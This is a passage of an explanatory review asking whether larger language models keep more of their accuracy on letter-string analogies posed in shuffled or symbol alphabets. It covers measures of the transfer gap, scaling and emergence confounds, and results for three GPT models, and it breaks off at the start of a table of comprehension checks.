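# Does scale improve out-of-distribution generalisation in language models? Model size and analogies in new alphabets

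## Letter-string analogies, new alphabets and model scale

A letter-string analogy is a puzzle that shows one string of letters changing into another and asks for the same change to a new string. For example, if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become? Most people answer *ijl*. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict the next piece of text from large amounts of writing. By late 2022, at least one of them solved such puzzles about as well as university students. Models of that period did worse when researchers kept the puzzle but changed the alphabet, either by shuffling the letters or by replacing them with symbols in a stated order. Researchers can test whether larger models lose less accuracy when the alphabet changes, which is a small part of the wider question of whether scale helps models apply what they have learned to unfamiliar material.

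Larger models usually score higher on familiar tasks. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), which surveys results on several kinds of analogy, reports that larger models did better at analogies between stories, though their advantage shrank as the stories grew longer. A larger model may score higher on familiar material because it has a better grasp of a rule that works for any ordered set, or because it has memorised more of the sequences and examples used in the test. Either would raise accuracy in the ordinary alphabet, but only a better grasp of the rule should raise it as much in an alphabet that is new to the model.

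Researchers disagree about whether models fail on unfamiliar versions because they lack analogical reasoning or only because they have trouble with other demands of the task. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, treat the question as open. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) still cites evidence on both sides.

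### Copycat and the choice of a correct answer

The puzzles come from research on human thought. Hofstadter (1984), in *The Copycat Project*, proposed the alphabet as a domain small enough to contain almost nothing but analogy, and planned a computer program, Copycat, to solve problems in it. Letters in this domain have an order but no shape, sound or meaning. Melanie Mitchell developed the program with him. Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, described its limited knowledge of the alphabet, chiefly which letter comes directly before or after another and which two are at the ends. Copycat had no record that *s* is the nineteenth letter, and its alphabet was not circular, so *z* had no successor.

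Even here one example fits many rules. For *abc* to *abd* and the target *ijk*, Mitchell gives four:

- *ijl*: replace the rightmost letter with its successor.
- *ijd*: replace the rightmost letter with *d*.
- *ijk*: replace every *c* with *d* (there are none).
- *abd*: replace any string with *abd*.

Hofstadter listed eleven rules for the target *pqrs* that lead to nine different answers, and he did not claim that the list was complete. He also denied that any fixed rule would always pick the best answer. "Replace the rightmost letter with its successor" works for *ijk*, but for *iijjkk* most people change the whole last pair and answer *iijjll*. The rule fails for *xyz* because nothing follows *z*. Many people then find *wyz* the most satisfying answer because they see *xyz* as the mirror image of *abc* at the other end of the alphabet, and so move the first letter back instead of the last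 letter forward.

Studies of language models nevertheless score only one answer as correct, usually the one that most people prefer. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, call answers like *ijd* literal but valid, yet tests mark them wrong. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, examined 184 human answers that counted as errors and found that 38.59% of them followed a consistent alternative rule. Accuracy in these tests therefore measures agreement with a conventional answer. This need not distort a comparison between alphabets if a solver gives literal answers equally often in each. But if it gives them only when the characters are unfamiliar, its accuracy will fall even though it is still applying a rule.

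Scoring is also all-or-nothing. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) counts a three-letter answer as correct only if the model ranks the right letter first in all three places. Partial credit for copied letters would hide failures on the letter that has to change. For example, after seeing two worked examples of a predecessor problem, a Gemma model (Gemma is Google's family of openly downloadable models) got the unchanged third letter right every time and the letter that had to change right in 23.6% of cases.

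### The six transformations of Webb, Holyoak and Lu

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) turned the puzzles into a systematic test for a language model. The paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, and most later work on new alphabets borrows from its problem set, which has six transformations.

| Transformation | Example | Does the answer need a letter that the string lacks? |
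|---|---|---|
| Extend sequence | a b c d → a b c d e | Yes |
| Successor | a b c d → a b c e | Yes |
| Predecessor | b c d e → a c d e | Yes |
| Remove redundant letter | a b b c d e → a b c d e | No |
| Fix alphabetic sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e | Yes |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e | No |

*Response* (Hodel and West, 2023), a reply to the paper, points out the difference in the last column. To remove a repeated letter or to sort, a solver needs only the letters it is given, while the other four transformations require it to fetch a letter from the alphabet. Removing a repeat does not require knowing the alphabet's order, so a model can succeed at it in a new alphabet without using that alphabet. An average over all six transformations mixes these cases.

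In a *zero-generalisation* problem the new string has the same form as the example and differs only in its letters: *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, so *i j k l* becomes *i j k m*. The harder problems add one, two or three further differences between the example and the new string. The target may

- use numbers (1 2 3 4),
- double each letter (i i j j k k l l),
- run to twice the length,
- run backwards (l k j i),
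- carry an *x* after every letter (i x j x k x l x), or
- skip every second letter (i k m o).

The model in the experiment was text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. It received 300 problems at each level of difficulty with no training on the task (zero-shot). Fifty-seven undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, solved 28 problems each. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.31), and most of this lead came from zero-generalisation problems. Added generalisations lowered the accuracy of both, and the model and the students tended to do worse on the same problem types (a correlation of 0.7). Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had a very general capacity to find and extend relational patterns.

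This is now a historical result about one model, and the comparison with people has not held up well. When Lewis and Mitchell gave the zero-generalisation problems to new participants recruited online, they did better than the Los Angeles students. GPT-3 scored roughly as before, but it and two later OpenAI models were generally below the new human average. The change came mainly from the sample of people or the way they were tested. The original test also did not include an unfamiliar alphabet. It extended problems in the ordinary alphabet and added a few everyday sequences, such as *cold, cool, warm, hot*, whose order a model could learn from any large body of English text.

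### Shuffled, Greek and symbol alphabets

In this research, a new alphabet is any ordering of characters that is given in the prompt (the text the model receives) and differs from the ordinary Latin alphabet. Three kinds appear repeatedly in the studies.

A *shuffled alphabet* keeps the Latin letters but moves some or all of them. Hodel and West moved all 26, in an order that begins x y l k w b, so the successor of *k* is *w*. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters and made seven alphabets at each level. A light shuffle can leave a problem almost unchanged. In one of their examples, *b* and *u* trade places, *a u c d* becomes *a u c e*, and the solver must make the same change to *i j k l*. The answer is *i j k m*, as in the ordinary alphabet, so a model that ignored the new order would still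 get it right.

*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) used Greek letters, a milder kind of novelty, to test *near transfer*, which means applying a known rule to slightly unfamiliar material. Children aged seven to nine and adults saw the letters, while the models read the letters' names (alpha, beta and so on) because they could recite the Greek alphabet in that form when asked. The Greek order was therefore less familiar to the models than the Latin one, but not new.

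A *symbol alphabet* is an ordered list of non-letter characters. Stevenson and colleagues used one beginning `* @ % !` to test *far transfer*, which is transfer to very unfamiliar material. Lewis and Mitchell made lists of 10 and 15 symbols. Keyboard symbols are common in text but have no customary order, so a model has no familiar order to recall or override. In a shuffled alphabet, the stated order conflicts with the usual one, which the model has seen many times. Failures in the two kinds of alphabet may therefore have different causes.

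A small invented example shows what the change of alphabet demands. Take eight symbols in this order:

`& % + @ = ^ ! /`

If `& % +` becomes `& % @`, what does `@ = ^` become?

1. Read the order. The list puts `&` first, `%` second, and so on up to `/`, which is eighth.
2. Find each character's position. The example runs from 1 2 3 to 1 2 4, and the new string is 4 5 6.
3. Infer the rule. The first two positions stay the same and the last goes up by one.
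4. Apply it to the new string: 4 5 6 becomes 4 5 7.
5. Turn the positions back into characters. The seventh symbol is `!`, so the answer is `@ = !`.

A solver does not have to count. Copycat, for example, had no numbered positions and worked from neighbour to neighbour, but it would still need the list to determine that `!` comes after `^`.

In Latin letters, the same problem changes *abc* to *abd* and asks for the matching change to *def*. The positions are the same, and the answer is *deg*. A language model can skip the first step here because it learned the order of the alphabet in training, whereas with symbols it has to take the order from the prompt. With letters, it can also skip the second and fifth steps, because *g* follows *f* in so much text that the model doesn't need to look up either position. If the training text also included puzzles of this type with their solutions, the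 model may have little left to do even in the third and fourth steps. A correct answer in Latin letters could therefore come from the full procedure, something close to recall, or anything in between.

### What scale means

Scale here means a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and by extension the amount of data and computation used in training. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and its training text was drawn from a dataset of more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The computation a model uses while answering, for instance to write out intermediate steps, is a separate quantity, and a small model can use much more of it than a large one.

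A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to models of several sizes in order to predict the performance of others. A common form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the model's average error in predicting text that its developers held back from training, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no amount of scale removes, and A, B, a and b are constants that the fit supplies. Each tenfold increase in N divides the middle term by the same factor, so the gains continue but get smaller in absolute size. The computation needed for training grows roughly with N times D.

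Such a law describes error on text like the training text and makes no direct prediction about an alphabet invented for a test. Other scaling laws predict accuracy on tasks. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) fits such laws for arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation, using models within a narrow band of training computation, 7.8 × 10^22 to 1.5 × 10^23 operations. It then checks them against five other models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many of the predictions were within about 5 points of the true score, with a slight tendency to overestimate the models with the most training computation. A forecast for shuffled or symbol alphabets would need its own measurements at several model sizes, and its curve might not run parallel to the one for the ordinary alphabet.

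To isolate the effect of scale, researchers have to know how large the models are. Meta publishes sizes for its Llama models and Google for Gemma, and Stevenson and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Gemma-2 at 9 and 27 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no sizes for the GPT-4 and Claude models in these studies. A difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may reflect parameter count, data, training methods or all three. Factors other than size can matter a lot. Webb and colleagues compared text-davinci-003 with earlier GPT-3 variants, all of which they described as adaptations of one base model. Text-davinci-003 did particularly well, and they attributed its ability to several factors.

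### Out-of-distribution problems and counterfactual tasks

Material is *in-distribution* for a model if it resembles the model's training data, and *out-of-distribution* if it does not. Checking this requires access to the training data, which companies keep secret for commercial models. Outsiders therefore have to infer that material is out-of-distribution from how rare it probably is.

The inference is weaker for some puzzles than for others. During peer review, Webb and colleagues accepted that GPT-3 might have trained on letter-string problems, since a number of web pages discuss them. They had asked GPT-3 about this, but Hodel and West thought that was weak evidence. ChatGPT gave Hodel and West examples of such problems when asked, but they called this circumstantial because ChatGPT had trained on more data than GPT-3. They thought even full access to the training data would hardly settle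 the matter, since one would have to rule out every variant as well as every exact copy.

A randomly shuffled alphabet is a safer case. Twenty-six letters have about 4 × 10^26 possible orders, so a freshly drawn one is almost certainly absent from any training text, although the general idea of a scrambled alphabet does appear there because ciphers use it. Once a paper has printed its shuffled alphabet, later models may train on it. Low accuracy doesn't show that an alphabet was new to a model, because a model can also fail at familiar things.

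*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the *counterfactual task*, a familiar task with one of its usual conventions changed, which can be used without proof that the test problems are novel. Formally, a task is a function f_w that maps an input x to an output y under a set of conditions w. The tester keeps the general procedure and replaces the default w with another. In base 10, for example, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9, where a column carries over at nine, the same digits add up to 100. Carrying works the same way in both bases, but a memorised answer of 89 would be wrong in base 9. The method requires only a departure from the default conditions, which cover most examples in ordinary text, so base-9 sums may still appear in the training data. Letter-string problems in a new alphabet are counterfactual tasks in which the changed convention is the order of the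 characters.

A model might fail such a task because it did not understand the new convention. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much simpler question that has different answers under the old and new conditions. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one (10 follows 8). Lewis and Mitchell adapted this to alphabets by asking which character comes just before or after another.

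Wu and colleagues attribute a drop in accuracy to reliance on the default only if the two versions are about equally hard, which a comprehension check cannot establish. A new alphabet requires looking characters up, so the extra steps alone could lower accuracy somewhat. Webb raised a similar objection to Hodel and West's problems before they had tested any people, predicting that people would also find the changed versions much harder. Hodel and West then gave the problems to 121 undergraduates, whose accuracy stayed high. They took this as confirmation that the problems were sound, but did not treat human performance as a measure of how hard a problem is for a language model.

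## How to tell whether a larger model transfers better

The statement that larger models transfer better can mean three different things:

- Larger models score higher on unfamiliar problems.
- The *transfer gap*, which is accuracy on the familiar version of the problems minus accuracy on the unfamiliar version, shrinks as models grow.
- The gap disappears, so that large models do equally well on both versions.

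A larger model can improve on unfamiliar problems without narrowing the gap between its scores on familiar and unfamiliar ones, as when it gains 20 points in both the ordinary alphabet and a shuffled one. The gap can also narrow without closing, for example from 40 points to 20. A higher score on unfamiliar problems is useful in itself, but it doesn't show that the larger model depends less on having met the material before. The gap is more direct evidence of that, although whether it has shrunk can depend on the measure used.

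### Three measures of the gap

Let p_F be a model's accuracy on the familiar version and p_U its accuracy on the unfamiliar version. Then:

- transfer gap = p_F − p_U
- retention = p_U / p_F
- log-odds gap = ln(p_F / (1 − p_F)) − ln(p_U / (1 − p_U))

The log-odds gap is the difference between accuracies after each is converted to the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. An accuracy of 0.80, for example, gives odds of 4 to 1. The conversion stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where accuracy can't fall or rise much further.

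To see how much the measures can conflict, suppose a small model solves 60% of the familiar problems and 15% of the unfamiliar ones, while a large model solves 80% and 30%.

| | Small model | Large model | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar accuracy | 0.60 | 0.80 | Higher |
| Unfamiliar accuracy | 0.15 | 0.30 | Higher |
| Transfer gap | 0.45 | 0.50 | Slightly wider |
| Retention | 0.25 | 0.375 | Better |
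| Log-odds gap | 2.14 | 2.23 | Almost none |

The transfer gap widened because the large model gained 20 percentage points on familiar problems but only 15 on unfamiliar ones. Retention rose because accuracy doubled on unfamiliar problems but increased by only a third on familiar ones. The odds of a correct answer improved by similar factors, 2.7 on familiar problems and 2.4 on unfamiliar ones.

The transfer gap is the easiest to apply, since it gives the number of extra failures to expect per hundred problems. Retention gives the share of a model's accuracy on the familiar version that it keeps on the new one, but the comparison depends on counting successes. Counting errors instead makes the large model look worse, because the new version multiplies its errors by 3.5 and the small model's by 2.1. The log-odds gap is the same size whether one counts successes or errors, so it is better for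 comparing models with different accuracy on the familiar version. However, it is harder to interpret, and it becomes unstable when a model gets nearly everything right or wrong.

Psychologists have the same problem when they compare groups of people. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that response probabilities are interesting only as far as they reflect some underlying quantity, so a researcher has to specify how the two are related. Two factors have an *interaction* when the effect of one, such as a new alphabet, depends on the other, such as model size. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, stress that a change of measurement scale can remove any interaction except a crossover. If a larger model did better than a small one on familiar problems but worse on unfamiliar ones, that would be a crossover,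 and no change of scale could remove it. The invented case has no crossover, so a claim that its gap widened or narrowed holds only for a particular measure.

The choice of measure matters less when accuracy on familiar inputs barely changes with model size. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested models on text split into different pieces from those they normally receive. On a multilingual mathematics test, models of 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored 44 to 45 with normal text. With the altered text, the smallest model lost 21% of its score and the largest lost 16%. Because their scores on normal text were so similar, all three measures show a narrower gap for the largest model.

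### A regression on size and familiarity

With results from several models, a researcher can estimate the change in the log-odds gap directly:

logit(p) = b0 + b1 log N + b2 U + b3 (log N × U)

Here p is the probability of a right answer, logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), N is the number of parameters, and U is 1 for an unfamiliar item and 0 for a familiar one. With log N in base 10, each tenfold increase in size adds b1 to the log-odds of success on familiar items and b1 + b3 on unfamiliar ones. The log-odds gap at size N (familiar minus unfamiliar) is −(b2 + b3 log N). As long as familiar items are ahead, the gap narrows with size if b3 is positive, widens if b3 is negative, and stays the same if b3 is zero.

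If the small model in the invented case had 10 billion parameters and the large one 100 billion, b3 would be about −0.09. With 100 separate problems for each combination of model and version, its 95% interval would run from about −1.0 to 0.85. The log-odds gap would widen from 2.1 to 3.2 at the lower end of that interval and narrow to 1.3 at the upper end. An 80% chance of telling a b3 of −0.09 from zero would require about 20,000 problems per combination. An interval that includes zero is therefore evidence of a constant gap only if it is narrow.

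The regression assumes that log-odds are the right measurement scale. Domingue (2022) warns that conventional regressions tend to produce spurious interactions when their assumptions don't suit the way the outcome is measured. For example, a straight-line regression on raw accuracy would show the invented gap widening. Models from the same family also tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. For that reason, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), which applies this regression to gaps between languages, lets the effect of size vary by family.

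### Effective robustness

Research on image classifiers offers another approach, which is to ask whether a model does better on unfamiliar material than its familiar accuracy would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that scores 0.80 on the standard test and 0.75 on a shifted one, and another that scores 0.90 and 0.76. The latter wins on the shifted test but loses 14 points to the other's 5. Their measure, *effective robustness*, is

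ρ(f) = acc_2(f) − β(acc_1(f))

where acc_1 and acc_2 are model f's accuracies on the standard and shifted tests. The function β gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a given standard accuracy. They estimated it by fitting a line, on log-odds axes, to 78 models trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

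Size alone did not move image classifiers off such a line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) varied model size and other settings for classifiers of small photographs and tested them on a newly collected set of similar pictures. A single line fitted the results almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). Better models did better on the new pictures, but only by as much as their accuracy on familiar pictures predicted. Taori and colleagues found that training on more diverse data was the only change that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and even that did not always help.

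The gap can shrink even when effective robustness is zero. If the line is steeper than 1 on log-odds axes, the log-odds gap narrows as models move up it. Effective robustness therefore measures whether size helps beyond its effect on familiar accuracy. In the invented case, a line with a slope of 1 through the small model would predict that the large model scores 0.32 on unfamiliar problems. It scores 0.30, so its effective robustness would be −0.02.

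The method requires a stable line, which not every shift produces. Miller and colleagues found that classifiers with 95% accuracy on tissue images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from chance (about 50%) to 95% on images from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data.

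*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applied the measure to language models, using a line fitted to models that had been fully trained on the familiar question set. Commercial chatbots are harder to place on such a line because their training data differ. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses this problem for image models, where a test set familiar to one model may not be familiar to another, so a single familiar test is a poor baseline for both. The ordinary alphabet is probably familiar to every language model, but letter-string puzzles may not be. Even if they were, a line fitted to three or four models would be a weak baseline.

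### Ceilings, floors and exact matches

Once a model solves every familiar problem, its score on them cannot rise, so any improvement on unfamiliar problems shrinks the gap, even if harder familiar problems would have shown an equal improvement. Measuring the gap in log-odds does not fix this. An accuracy of 1.00 has infinite log-odds, and a rise from 98 to 99 correct answers out of 100 adds 0.7 to the log-odds, although it could easily be luck.

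A small gap between a model's scores on familiar and new problems may mean only that it fails at both. If a model scores 0.05 on familiar problems and 0.02 on new ones, the gap of 3 points isn't evidence of good transfer. In the tokenisation study, the 4-billion-parameter model often failed to follow the instructions on multiple-choice tests, and its robustness scores were arbitrary or even negative. Guessing gives a score of about 25% on questions with four options, but almost zero on letter-string problems where the model writes its own answer.

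The choice of problems can also create a floor. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because one model, ResNet-50, had misclassified them. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance, and stronger ones improved drastically. The selection caused this pattern, which on a plot looks like a threshold at which robustness appears. Puzzles chosen because one language model failed them could produce the same pattern.

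Scoring matters too. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), point out that if a model gets each token right with probability q, and an answer has L tokens, the probability of a fully correct answer is roughly

accuracy ≈ q^L

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is not strictly true. For an answer of four tokens, one per letter, q values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give accuracies of about 0.06, 0.24 and 0.66. If a larger model raises q from 0.7 to 0.9 in the ordinary alphabet and from 0.5 to 0.7 in a new one, the difference in q between the alphabets stays at 0.20, but the gap in exact-match accuracy grows from 0.18 to 0.42. A new alphabet may also increase L if its characters take more tokens.

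For letter strings, scoring only the letters that have to change avoids both this distortion and credit for copied letters, whether the score is accuracy or the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

### Apparent jumps

The formula is also relevant to whether transfer could appear suddenly at some model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many such jumps come from the scoring. When they rescored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens instead of by exact match, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. More than 92% of the emergent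 abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

Later work limits this explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two multiple-choice exams by the probability a model assigned to the right option and by the Brier score, a continuous measure of prediction error. Both measures still changed sharply once the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

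Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that jumps can also come from the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. This matters especially for unfamiliar material. They trained small models with hundreds of different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not, even under a continuous measure of error. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seed. An apparent change in the transfer gap between two models could likewise be due to their seeds.

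### What else changes with size

Models of different sizes often also differ in developer, training data, release date and *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters, none of which had been through post-training. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 averaged 7 points higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on tasks like those in the tests, and the newer models' advantage vanished. This suggests that the newer models had scored higher mostly because they had more practice at that type of task.

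A newer model may also have trained on more letter-string puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, which would raise its score on those puzzles and might widen the gap between that score and its score on shuffled alphabets. Training the models further on ordinary-alphabet puzzles would even out this difference in practice. Training them on shuffled alphabets too would make those alphabets more familiar and partly defeat the purpose of the test.

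Post-training can have a large effect on retention at a fixed size. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) disturbed models' choice of tokens as they worked through GSM8K problems and measured retention, the share of normally solved problems that they still got right. Under the mildest disturbance, retention among Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters was 59% without post-training and 93% with it. At half a billion parameters it was about 6% either way, so a study of only the post-trained models would find a much stronger benefit of size than a study of only the others. Without post-training, retention also fell from 59% at 32 billion parameters to 39% at 72 billion.

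Differences in training data can hide an effect of size or look like one. *Caliper* (2026) measured how much accuracy models lost on questions about cause and effect when the wording changed. Five models of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters lost 7.6 points on average, and nine models of 70 to 671 billion lost 6.7. On one type of question the smallest model, Phi-3-mini, lost less than the models of 7 to 8 billion, plausibly because its training included synthetic textbooks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used test results from thousands of models and found that scores vary substantially even among models trained with similar amounts of computation. The best mathematics scores at a given level of computation also kept rising with later releases, so when old small models are compared with new large ones, an effect of release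 date can look like an effect of size.

### A design that isolates size

To isolate the effect of parameter count, a developer would train models of five or more sizes on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer and several random seeds at each size. Larger models would still use more training computation, but equalising computation would mean training them on less text, so the comparison would no longer isolate parameter count. All the models would then go through the same post-training, or none.

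The test would pose the same underlying problems in the ordinary alphabet and in many freshly drawn ones. The problems would vary in difficulty to keep most models' scores away from the floor and the ceiling, and the test would include a comprehension check. Every model would get the same prompt and the same limit on computation while answering. The developer would publish b3 and its interval, along with both accuracies for every model and seed so that readers could calculate any of the gap measures.

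Few groups can afford to train a large model from many seeds. Zhao and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive, and in their language model tests they instead reset the last layers of existing Qwen models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and retrained them from 80 different starting points. Outside researchers can usually do no better than compare sizes within one published family, released at the same time and with the same post-training, and repeat the comparison in other families.

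## Shuffled and symbol alphabets given to three GPT models

The first tests of letter-string analogies in new alphabets used OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, and none of the tests varied model size alone. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The tests show how much accuracy these models lost in an unfamiliar alphabet and whether newer models lost less.

### One shuffled alphabet with longer steps

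Hodel and West tested text-davinci-003, the GPT-3 model from the original study by Webb and colleagues, on a single random ordering of the 26 letters, which begins `x y l k w b` and later runs `t n j r q a`. The prompt stated this order and then gave the problem. They also lengthened the steps from one place in the original problems to two. For example, *x y l k* becomes *x y l b*, because *b* is two places after *k*. Likewise, *t n j r* should become *t n j a*, because *a* is two places after *r*. In the extend, successor and predecessor problems, only the letter that changes takes the longer step. In the other three types, each letter of an ordered string is two places from the next. GPT-3 answered 50 problems of each type.

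Its accuracy was below 0.1 on four of the six transformations: extending a sequence, successor, predecessor and fixing a sequence. On removing a repeated letter and sorting, its accuracy stayed roughly within the range Webb and colleagues had reported for the ordinary alphabet.

Both the new alphabet and the longer steps lowered the scores. In the first version of their paper, from August 2023, Hodel and West also gave GPT-3 two-place steps in the ordinary alphabet. Accuracy dropped to about 0.3 on extending a sequence and below 0.2 on predecessor problems. Since accuracy on predecessor problems was already that low, shuffling the alphabet while keeping two-place steps could have reduced it by at most 20 percentage points. Five-place steps in the ordinary alphabet lowered accuracy about as much as two-place steps in the shuffled alphabet.

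Hodel and West also tested the shuffled alphabet with the original one-place steps, which comes closest to isolating the effect of the alphabet. GPT-3 did better than with two-place steps but worse than in the ordinary alphabet. It kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every transformation except predecessor. Hodel and West treat this as a check that the model understood the new order, although 30% is a low threshold for that. Listing the ordinary alphabet in the prompt made little difference, so the extra sentence probably did not cause the drop in accuracy.

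Hodel and West concluded that GPT-3 did well only on simple problems in the ordinary alphabet, which its training text probably contained. The failure with five-place steps fits this conclusion, because such puzzles must be rare in training text. But a model that can move one place along any alphabet, and can't reliably count further, would fail in the same way. Webb and colleagues later argued that counting was the main obstacle in shuffled alphabets.

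### Problems that need no new letter

Hodel and West suggest that GPT-3 coped with removing a repeat and with sorting because neither task required it to produce a letter that was missing from the string. This explanation works well for removing a repeat, which doesn't depend on the order of the alphabet.

Sorting is harder to explain this way. It needs no new letter, but the solver has to know which of two letters comes first, and only the list in the prompt gives the order of a shuffled alphabet. If GPT-3 sorted as well as before, it must have used the new order to some extent.

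GPT-3 may not have sorted as well as before. The main text of the paper's 2024 version groups sorting with removal, but a caption reports a significant decline on every transformation except removal. When the letters were five places apart in the ordinary alphabet, GPT-3 scored above 0.1 only on removal. It therefore mostly failed to sort widely spaced letters even in an order that must have appeared many times in its training data.

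Lewis and Mitchell's 2024 conference paper found that people clearly outperformed the GPT models on most transformations, including sorting. The exceptions were extending a sequence, which does need a new letter, and, for GPT-3 only, removing a repeat. The need for a new letter therefore explains only part of the pattern. Removing a repeat is the only transformation on which GPT-3 still performed well with new alphabets in both studies, so including it in an average makes the drop in performance look smaller.

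### Twenty-eight shuffled alphabets and nine symbol alphabets

A result from one shuffled alphabet could depend on that order. Lewis and Mitchell's longer study, a 2024 preprint published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, used 28 shuffled alphabets, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, and nine symbol alphabets. Its simple problems, which Webb and colleagues call zero-generalisation problems, kept the one-place step, so the main change was the alphabet. The study had 420 simple problems for the ordinary alphabet and 420 for each level of shuffling.

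Lewis and Mitchell recruited 263 people online and excluded four who failed attention checks. Each person received 14 problems. The models were text-davinci-003 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token. The prompt listed the alphabet, even when it was the ordinary one, and ended with an open bracket for the answer. They cut off each response at the closing bracket, which left no room for written reasoning. Of the three prompts they tried, they kept Hodel and West's because it worked best for all the models. A prompt modelled on the instructions for people, including a worked example, gave lower accuracy.

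These are the average accuracies over all the alphabets tested, by the number of added generalisations (such as doubled letters):

| Added generalisations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.754 | 0.488 | 0.350 | 0.452 |
| One | 0.358 | 0.333 | 0.175 | 0.271 |
| Two | 0.317 | 0.194 | 0.131 | 0.219 |
| Three | 0.260 | 0.160 | 0.078 | 0.195 |

On the simple problems, people did about equally well in every alphabet. The models did worse in the shuffled alphabets than in the ordinary one, and their performance dropped sharply again with symbols.

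The figures in the table mix familiar and unfamiliar alphabets, so they understate the difference between the two. Stevenson and colleagues put the GPT models' accuracy in the ordinary alphabet at about 60% in this study. If that was the average of the three models on simple problems, the table implies an average of about 39% in the new alphabets, a transfer gap of roughly 21 points and retention of about 65%. This is a rough estimate for the three models together, so it can't show whether the gap differed between them.

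The trend across levels of shuffling also needs careful interpretation, because a light shuffle leaves many problems unchanged. Of the 175 neighbouring pairs in the seven alphabets with two letters moved, 28 (16%) included a moved letter. With 20 letters moved, the share was 94%. A model that always used the ordinary alphabet would therefore do worse as more letters moved, because the usual answer would be wrong more often. Separate results for problems with and without a moved letter would show whether heavier shuffling also makes the affected problems harder.

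The drop in accuracy from shuffled letters to symbols is less certain than it looks. The simple symbol problems were all successor or predecessor problems, whereas the average for shuffled alphabets covers all six transformations, including the removal of a repeat. There were also only 40 symbol problems, so at an accuracy of 0.5 the 95% interval is about 15 percentage points on either side. The contrast between people and models is better supported than the contrast between letters and symbols, because people did well on the same mix of symbol problems.

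### What the comprehension checks found

Lewis and Mitchell checked the models' comprehension by asking for the next or previous character. All three models were perfect or nearly perfect on pairs of letters that had stayed in their usual places. The results below are for pairs with at least one moved letter, and for symbols. GPT-3 was no longer available when the researchers ran the previous-character test.

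| Alphabet | GPT-3, next | GPT-3.5, next | GPT-4, next | GPT-3.5, previous | GPT-4, previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
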